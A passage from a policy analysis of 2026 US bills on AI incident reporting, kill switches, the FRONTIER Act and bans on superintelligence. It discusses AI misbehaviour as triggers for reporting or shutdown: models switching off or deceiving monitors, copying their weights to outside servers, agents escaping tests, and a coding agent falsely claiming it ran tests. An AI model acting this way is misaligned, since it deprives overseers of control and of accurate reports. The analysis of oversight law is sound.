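| D | Evidence that the model, "when unprompted", can automate AI research or materially speed it up | Yes |
| E | The ability to give material help with CBRN weapons or explosives | Yes |
| F | A near miss involving any of the above | Yes |
| G | Anything else the Secretary adds by regulation | Yes |

Paragraph A covers scheming and much of loss of control. The odd phrase "behavior expressing" probably means that a developer has to report what looks like an attempt without first proving what the model was trying to do. That would avoid a problem with Hawley and Blumenthal's definition of scheming, which depends on purpose.

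Paragraph A could, however, cover many trivial events. A coding agent that claims to have run tests when it hasn't has arguably deceived its operator, and a popular model might do this thousands of times a day. Unlike Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, Moran's imposes fines for failing to report, so the broad wording matters more. The bill also directs Commerce to "minimize unnecessary ambiguity, duplication, and undue reporting burden", which officials could use to let companies group minor cases together.

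Paragraphs C and E cover abilities, so a developer might have to report a model before it had done anything wrong. Paragraph D covers the ability to do AI research only if a model shows it "when unprompted". Models mostly do AI research because somebody asks them to, so the paragraph might not cover a model that automated half a laboratory's work on request.

Paragraph F would require a developer to report a near miss only if luck prevented the harm. For example, a developer would have to report an AI agent's attempt to open the valves at a water plant if it failed because the plant happened to be closed for repairs. If the developer's own monitor had stopped the agent, paragraph F would not apply, though paragraph A would probably cover the attempt. The limit makes more sense for misuse, because without it a company might have to report every request for a nerve agent that its filters blocked.

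### Behaviour that appears only in tests

Paragraph A excludes behaviour in tests only if the behaviour comes "solely" from an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model is not in production deployment, and the behaviour does not indicate that the model would act similarly once deployed.

In Apollo Research's tests of o1 before its release, the model sometimes tried to switch off its monitoring. Under Moran's bill, OpenAI could have left this out of a report if it judged that o1 would not behave that way with customers. The exclusion would not have applied if Apollo had run the same test a month after release.

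Some exclusion is necessary, because otherwise the companies that test most thoroughly would have the most to report. But the third condition requires the developer to predict how a model will behave in deployment, which the test was supposed to help it learn. A company with a launch next week has an obvious reason to dismiss a bad result. Requiring a one-line notice of every excluded result would have let officials check those decisions with little effort.

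A model copying itself to an outside server during a test would usually be reportable. If the test was of something else, such as programming, the exclusion would not apply because the test was not designed to elicit an escape. Even if the test was of self-replication, paragraph B covers evidence that weights "have been exfiltrated" and has no equivalent exclusion for that evidence.

### Seven days, and what happens to the report

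A developer would have seven days to report after it knows, or reasonably believes, that a listed event has happened. Under Commerce's 2024 proposal, the government could have waited about four months for a report. Commerce would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, but the bill doesn't set a deadline for them. A developer could report what it knows and add the rest later.

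The Secretary would then have to notify ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if the risk is imminent or ongoing, and within 30 days otherwise. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Nathaniel Moran's office, describes the 48-hour notice as covering evidence that a model can improve itself. The bill's text would require 48-hour notice of such evidence only if it presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

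Under the bill, nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for enforcing the reporting duty and for responding to a danger. An injured person could still sue, but would have to get the evidence some other way.

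This should make companies more willing to be honest, but the ban on using reports to "regulate" is quite broad. If ten reports showed that one developer's monitors kept failing, officials could act to prevent a specific danger but might not be able to use the reports to justify stricter rules for that developer.

A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. The developer would get notice and a chance of a hearing, and the Secretary would have to consider its good faith. A developer that reported promptly would owe nothing under this bill, however bad the escape, because the fine applies only to failures to report.

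A week before Moran's bill, Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, and two colleagues introduced a milder one in the House, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would have NIST set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws. Voluntary reporting might work for ordinary bugs, but it would do less about an embarrassing escape by an AI system, because a company has good reason to keep that quiet.

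### Who would need a kill switch

The second bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial services.

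A threshold set in dollars allows more computation as computing gets cheaper. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour and the chip performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in that time, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 operations, a little below the 10^26 in Biden's order. If the rental price halved, the threshold would double to about 1.4 × 10^26. But if better training methods are making each operation more productive, the threshold should fall. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security that would run the scheme, would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for this when it did.

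The revenue test is harder to defend because a new company with no earlier sales could release an extremely capable model and stay outside the law until the following year. The phrase "such technology" might even refer to the particular model, which would give every new model the same grace period, though Congress presumably doesn't intend that.

Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down altogether. They would also have to report a "covered incident" to Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it.

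### What counts as a loss of control

A covered incident is any of four things, provided it happens outside red-teaming "or other structured testing":

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- the system concealing a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
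- a "loss-of-control scenario"

Deaths and damage are a separate trigger, so an incident can meet one of the other three without them. A model that hid its actions from a monitor, for example, would qualify even if nobody was hurt. The deaths and damage trigger covers accidents in which the system makes no attempt to evade human control, such as a faulty system giving ten patients the wrong dose. It may also cover misuse, such as a chatbot helping a poisoner, because the developer didn't intend that behavior, but it would apply only after ten people had died.

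Lieu and Moran's bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition is based mostly on Hawley and Blumenthal's list, and turns one of the seven items on that list, pursuing unintended goals, into the general test. Disobeying instructions now counts only in critical infrastructure "or another high-stakes context", which excludes a chatbot that writes 300 words when told to write 200. The definition still includes changing safety restrictions without permission and subverting monitoring or shutdown. It drops operating beyond the intended scope and harmful unpredictability, and adds a system gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

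This definition is better, but the word "goal" causes a new problem. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a piece of software by morning, and the agent removes a spending limit that is slowing it down. The agent is using forbidden means to pursue the goal it was given. On a strict reading, that isn't a loss of control, even though the list of examples includes changing safety restrictions. A court might decide that the examples count by themselves, but the drafters could have settled the point by writing "goal or method".

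### What Homeland Security could order

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take "proportionate" action, from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a covered incident had occurred. Under the bill, CISA would consider milder steps when it writes the rules, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the company would carry out the order itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers.

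The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied, after which officials could inspect. A company that ignored an order could be fined $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. If the company only just met the revenue test, 25 days of the higher fine would equal its annual revenue from the technology.

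A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, which seems a serious omission for an emergency power.

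### Why a shutdown power needs a tighter definition

The two bills ask for very different things when a model misbehaves:

| | AI Incident Reporting Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour in tests | Usually reportable, with a limited exclusion | Excluded |
| Near misses | Included if luck prevented the harm | No separate category |
| Time to report | 7 days | 15 days |
| What the government can do next | Investigate and respond under its existing powers | Order the model restricted or shut down |
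| Largest daily fine | $2 million | $20 million for defying an order |

A mistaken report wastes some staff time, whereas a mistaken shutdown could stop the software that a bank or hospital depends on. A rough rule is to act when

probability that the danger is real × harm prevented > cost of acting

If a hypothetical danger would do $100 million of damage and a $20,000 report would let officials prevent it, the report is worth making when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 0.02 percent. A shutdown that would prevent the same damage but cost customers $50 million is worth ordering only when that chance exceeds 50 percent. A reporting law can therefore use vague words like "suggesting", even if they produce many false alarms, but a shutdown law needs to rely on facts that officials can establish quickly and a court can check.

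Lieu and Moran used one definition for both incident reporting and emergency shutdown. Concealing an "action" from a monitor is a reasonable trigger for a report, but it is a very low threshold for the power to shut down a product with millions of users. The word "proportionate" is meant to keep the response small when the incident is small, but the Secretary decides how small.

A tighter definition need not require deaths. Ten deaths is a clear test, but it is met too late to be much use in an emergency. It would be better to keep the broad list for reports and allow an order only where there is good evidence of serious harm to come. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, since its emergency orders require "an imminent catastrophic risk", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

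### Latta, Gottheimer and Cantwell

The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, a June 2026 proposal by Ohio Republican Robert Latta, would protect AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about certain security risks (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would also let them agree to delay training or releasing a model, which would normally be a legal risk for competitors, if they first told the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing.

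Latta's list of risks includes "loss of operational control over critical infrastructure". This refers to control of systems such as a power grid, which could be lost because a criminal attacked it with AI that did exactly what the criminal wanted. The bill's next paragraph covers loss of control over the AI itself, which it describes as AI substantially reducing people's ability to "oversee, evaluate, monitor, control, contain" or switch it off, including through deception. That paragraph sets no minimum severity and applies during training and testing, so the model that copies itself to an outside server would fit well.

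Latta could use a broad definition because his amendment allows companies to act but doesn't require them to. Companies might use safety as an excuse to avoid competing, so a company relying on the exemption would have to prove its good faith, and the government could ask a court to stop the arrangement. If the Gladstone report was right that the race between companies makes accidents more likely, the exemption may be one of the more useful ideas of the year.

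Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct NIST to write standards for tracking AI agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them in real time and letting people revoke their access, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Gottheimer said agents were "running loose in our networks, and nobody can see them". Good identification would help a company refuse an unknown agent, but it would help less against an agent that used a stolen password to pass as an ordinary employee.

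Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has published a policy framework rather than a bill. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require developers to promptly report "material" incidents, including agents that escape control, models with dangerous hacking abilities, failures of important safeguards, and AI that improves itself in unsafe ways. This list is close to Moran's. Limiting reports to "material" incidents might exclude the trivial cases that his paragraph A covers, but someone would have to define the term.

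### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the main case against the shutdown bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He called a government switch over communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raised free speech concerns. A 2010 proposal for an emergency internet switch failed partly over the same concerns. His worry is more convincing because the bill sets no expiry date and lets the Secretary deny an appeal by not responding.

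The sponsors can reply that the government already has such a power, with fewer rules. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent framework governs when officials may do this. That is a good argument for a statute, but Lieu and Moran's bill wouldn't remove the older power, so officials could still use it if they found the new limits inconvenient.

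The sponsors also claimed too much for the bill. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems behind both the Anthropic shutdown and the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the bill may cover neither. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* says the Anthropic order followed a report that researchers had got round a model's safeguards. That is a misuse problem, and it fell short of the bill's threshold of ten deaths. The intrusion began in an internal test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and the bill excludes testing.

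One concern is that a false alarm could disrupt infrastructure. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argued that the bill would build a point of failure into banking, power and water systems that come to depend on AI agents. The bill partly addresses this by directing CISA to consider backups and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and a service that runs on one company's servers already has a point of failure. Still, a hacker who gained control of the shutdown switch could do a lot of damage, and the bill sets no security standard for it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argued that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when. The bill does specify who would order a shutdown, but it gives weak guidance on when they should.

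Bill Gates objected that AI systems can't yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and he preferred mandatory monitoring. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warned that a switch might be hard to build. That seems unlikely for a model on the developer's own servers, because Anthropic cut off all its users in June. Such a switch would also stop an agent that was attacking somebody else's computers, as long as the model directing it still ran on the developer's machines, but it wouldn't affect a copy of the weights elsewhere.

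Gates was right about monitoring, though, because a shutdown switch is no help until someone knows it needs to be pressed. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), an opinion piece that Lieu's office posted in support of the bill, says that OpenAI's models roamed the internet "unchecked for four days".

The bill's clearest technical limit is open-weight models. Lieu conceded in a CNBC interview, posted as *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026), that the bill doesn't affect them, and called this "a difficult problem". Thierer added that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems and could put American companies at a disadvantage. Lieu replied that the bill, like crash tests for cars, wouldn't slow model development. Keeping a switch probably costs little. The larger commercial risk is that foreign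 customers will avoid software that the US government can turn off. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had already asked diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch", according to a Politico article posted as *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

The reports required by Moran's bill would be attractive to thieves because they would describe how safeguards failed and which models were good at hacking. The bill exempts the reports from freedom of information laws, preserves trade secret protection and orders Commerce to write procedures for protecting them, but it also lets Commerce share them with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. Because of this secrecy, the public might never learn that a model had escaped. To address the burden on industry, the bill would require Commerce to consult developers before setting the reporting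 thresholds.

### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with Moran as the only sponsor in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Latta amendment | Proposed in June; not law |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House |
| Cantwell framework | A policy outline with no legal force |

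The Senate has been no faster to act. Giella reported that in September it blocked Louisiana Republican John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would also have required developers to include a way to shut down their systems.

Lieu wants a vote on his bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and he gained some influence in November when House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus. If there is no vote, he will have to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, where Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) describes signs that incident reporting and kill switches might attract supermajorities in both chambers. Such measures may need that much support, since President Trump opposes binding AI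 rules and has promised to veto Democratic bills. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

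## The FRONTIER Act and catastrophe defined by numbers

On 23 July 2026, the day Lieu and Moran introduced their shutdown bill, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The bill defines catastrophe by the number of casualties or the cost of the damage, but it would also require developers to report a loss of control that hurt nobody.

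### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon
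- carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight or intervention
- does something, also without meaningful oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The numbers describe the risk, so a model can qualify before anyone is hurt.

The bill has three exclusions. One covers information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't rely on it just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. Another covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

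The bill's exclusion for public information may exempt a tool that gathers scattered facts about weapons for people with no expertise, a risk that worried Romney's group in 2024. A developer could argue that every fact was already in a library. Prosecutors could answer that a hundred technical papers are not "substantially similar" to a clear set of instructions, and the bill doesn't settle which argument is right.

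### Loss of control without a casualty count

The bill requires developers to report each "critical safety incident", a separate term that covers unauthorized access to, changes to, or removal of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; "loss of control of such model"; and some kinds of deception.

Obernolte and Trahan took most of this wording from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. They changed a few parts, as a comparison with the California text on Counsel Stack shows.

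| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Severity floor for catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count |
| Help with weapons | "Expert-level assistance" with CBRN weapons | Assistance "not publicly available" with CBRN or cyber weapons |
| Theft of or tampering with weights | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
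| Loss of control | Reportable if it causes death or bodily injury | Always reportable |
| Deceiving the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring | Reportable if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The same |

The FRONTIER Act's most important change from SB 53 is that it drops the injury requirement for loss of control. If a model copied itself to an outside server without hurting anyone, the FRONTIER Act would require a report, while SB 53 probably would not.

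The sponsors kept the condition on deception, so a developer might not have to report a model that tricked its monitors in a minor way but stayed under control. That seems like a mistake, because deception may be the first sign that a model is about to escape.

The FRONTIER Act also leaves "loss of control" undefined. The phrase could be read as broadly as Hawley and Blumenthal's definition, which covers trivial disobedience, or as narrowly as the one Stix and colleagues proposed, which covers only very costly events. A company could be fined up to $1 million a day for failing to report, so its lawyers would need to know which definition is closer to the bill's meaning. The bill gives officials no express power to define the phrase, but it would require them to write rules on how large developers identify critical incidents, and those rules might partly clarify it.

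A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Commerce Department once it had good reason to believe one had occurred. If there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Moran's reporting bill and the shutdown bill would allow more time. Members of the public could also send reports, which might help if a company's agent broke into somebody else's computers and the victim noticed first.

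### An example near the thresholds

Suppose that an agent built on a frontier model breaks out of a test, gets into a water company's computers and changes the treatment of one town's supply. The water makes 48 people seriously ill and does $900 million of damage to property. Both figures fall just under the bill's limits, and the bill provides no way to combine them. The table shows how small changes to this scenario would matter.

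| Version | Is the harm above the floor? | Report under the FRONTIER Act? | Report under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 people ill, $900 million of damage | No | Yes | Yes |
| 51 people ill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 48 people ill, and the water company's shares also lose $3 billion | No | Yes | Yes |
| Two towns a month apart, 30 people ill in each | Only if both attacks are one incident | Yes | Yes |
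| Engineers stop the agent before anyone drinks the water | No | Yes | Probably not |

The agent may have posed a catastrophic risk even in the first version. If 48 people fell ill, anyone could have foreseen that 51 might, and the government could act on what the agent might do next.

If a hacker directed the model at every step, people would not have lost control of it, and SB 53's clause on unsupervised cyberattacks would not apply. The federal bill covers that case by adding cyber weapons, provided the model's help wasn't publicly available.

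### Three sizes of developer

The bill places more duties on bigger companies, which must also meet the duties of the smaller ones.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past 36 months, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with Commerce; report regularly on catastrophic risk from internal use |
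| Very large | Over the same period, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor, which reports at least every six months |

A company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report an escape but wouldn't need a plan to prevent one.

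A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme and could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. Not allowing reductions is a mistake, because the thresholds for computing power need to fall as training methods improve.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The licensed assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations, would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The level is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. In the simplest reading, a model passes when

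expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm it would do

Suppose a model brings benefits of $50 billion a year, and the assessor values a life at $10 million. A disaster that killed 50,000 people would then count as a loss of $500 billion. If the model had a 5 percent chance of causing such a disaster each year, the expected annual loss would be $25 billion, and the model would pass. The model would fail only if that chance reached 10 percent.

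Some balancing makes sense because many dangerous abilities are also useful, but this test has two weaknesses. The company and its customers get much of the benefit, while the people killed may never have used the model. The test also compares total benefits with total risk, so a developer could pass without taking a cheap precaution that would halve the risk.

If a developer failed its assessment, the assessor would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or meant to do about them. It would not automatically have to withdraw its model. The bill's text doesn't directly require the developer to make the changes, though Commerce's regulations might.

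An assessor could lose its licence for approving models that turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. This gives assessors a good reason to report problems. But injured people could sue an assessor only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and the developer chooses its own assessor. The bill expressly bars paying the annual auditors according to what they find, but it leaves the rules on assessors' conflicts of interest to Commerce.

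A more basic problem is that there may be no assessors to hire. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first and hand it over gradually. Under the bill, the duty to hire an assessor begins a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client, so it would never begin if nobody qualified.

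### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power covers development and internal use, so officials could act before a model is released, which H.R. 9917 would not allow.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could request a hearing within ten days, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. The provisional order would lapse within 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, but could challenge a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could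 go to prison for up to ten years.

These limits are much better than those in H.R. 9917, which has no expiry date for orders. Their weak point is the definition of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is already any foreseeable and material one. Read literally, this lets the Secretary suspend any model that carries such a risk today, even if nobody expects a disaster soon and an assessor has found that the model's benefits outweigh the risk. A court would probably expect more, but the drafters could have required that the harm itself be imminent.

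The orders would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has complained, much as Rozenshtein did, that the government improvised a response to one frontier model without due process for the company. The bill would prevent some of this, but officials could still use export controls if their main reason was something other than catastrophic risk.

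### From the June draft to the November revision

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) shows that the draft already had the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. It would have applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its transparency and audit rules would have expired after three years. These developers would have had 15 days to report most incidents, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

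The draft would also have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models for the same three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws on frontier developers, including California's. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) lists two software and technology trade groups among the draft's supporters, and consumer groups and the AFL-CIO among those who objected to overriding state law. Lieu and his fellow co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

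Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split the draft into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The FRONTIER Act contains the rules for frontier developers. It shortened the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and dropped the three-year expiry.

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It isn't clear whether "new" would exempt laws already in force. The bar might do little to weaken oversight of loss of control, since the federal duty to report is wider than California's. But states couldn't impose stricter rules if the federal rule proved too weak.

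Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who has long warned about advanced AI, called the bill a "positive step" in the Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The bill had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped for a hearing that month.

After the midterm elections, Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of a version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, wrote that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him.

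Her revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. These rules would fill a gap in the July bill, which does not list such work among the routes to catastrophe. Designing a successor model does not itself hurt anyone, but each generation could be harder for people to understand and control than the one before it.

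### Two rival proposals

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic was quietly lobbying for a bill of its own. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, describes a similar threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. An independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the department.

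The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft differ mainly in who can order a halt to a model. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later. Under Anthropic's draft, only a federal judge could order a halt, after Commerce presented its evidence. A judge is a good check on political abuse, but waiting for a ruling could be dangerous if an agent were already spreading. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this safeguard, since Commerce forced it to cut off its newest models in June without going to court.

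Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* criticized the draft as lax and noted that AI companies might pay the evaluators. That conflict of interest is real, although the draft would forbid payments that compromised an evaluator's independence. The headline is misleading because the draft would let the government halt a model over a *risk* of 50 deaths or serious injuries, before any occur. Anthropic replied that the proposals were "sensible policies" it had been promoting openly since June.

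On 19 November, Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah), and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the other proposal, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties, and would let states adopt stronger rules. Senator Mark Warner's proposal with the same short name is unrelated.

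The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) does not define catastrophic risk or give a number of deaths or dollars. Its closest equivalent is Jacobs's description of an emergency power over models that "pose a serious and immediate danger". That phrase could cover a model likely to kill five people, which the FRONTIER Act's emergency power would not. It could also cover much less, depending on how one interprets "serious". The sponsors were still asking for advice on the bill's text.

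### For and against a number

The best reason for a severity floor is that it limits a powerful official, since "more than 50 people" is harder to interpret broadly than "serious". A floor also keeps a small office focused on the worst dangers. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the bill, praised its "targeted approach" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By using California's figures, Congress would also spare developers from measuring the same danger in two ways.

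The numbers provide less certainty than they seem to, because assessors would have to apply them to accidents that haven't happened. They would have to decide whether a model might seriously hurt 51 people rather than 49, and nobody can forecast that precisely. The bill also sets no minimum probability, requiring only that the risk be "material". Two honest assessors could therefore agree that a model had a one in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people and still disagree about whether that was a catastrophic risk.

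A floor can also keep warning signs from being reported. Europe's AI law requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* found that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software. One likely reason is that it was unclear what the law's definition covered. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by setting no floor for reports of loss of control, but companies could be similarly unsure about a phrase that Congress has left undefined.

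The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up slowly. If AI agents cheated 100,000 people out of $20,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might well treat it as 100,000 separate thefts. Supporters of the bill can reply that fraud laws already deal with this, and the bill leaves states free to enforce general laws of that kind. That reply doesn't work for the gradual handover of power to AI systems that Mowshowitz described, because no law forbids any single step of it and there might never be an incident to count.

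The FRONTIER Act sensibly applies its floor to emergency orders but not to most incident reports. The sponsors could also remove the floor from reports of scheming by deleting the words about "materially increased catastrophic risk" and making some allowance for trivial lies. A developer would then have to report a model that tricked its monitors, even if the model had not yet done anything worse.

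## Bills that define superintelligence in order to ban it

The FRONTIER Act would let a company build a model, however capable, as long as the company followed the rules and the Commerce Secretary didn't suspend the model. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to make superintelligence illegal. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

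### Two ways to qualify

The Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an artificial superintelligence. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a system would qualify in either of two ways:

- it exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities "across most domains"
- it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government

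The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the second test as the ability to "plan and execute" the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The extra words matter because a program that designs a deadly virus but needs a person to make and release it can't execute anything by itself.

The sponsors seem to have narrowed the definition during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Chatbots already match ordinary people at exams, translation and programming, so that wording might have banned products on sale. The table compares both versions with three other definitions.

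| Definition | Comparison with humans | Danger to humans | What a system must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, 2025 | Matches or exceeds them at most tasks | Could modify itself to get round human control | Both, and it must also work autonomously for long periods |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Matches or exceeds them across a broad range | Could disempower humanity | Either |
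| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Exceeds them across most domains | Could destroy or disempower humanity | Either |
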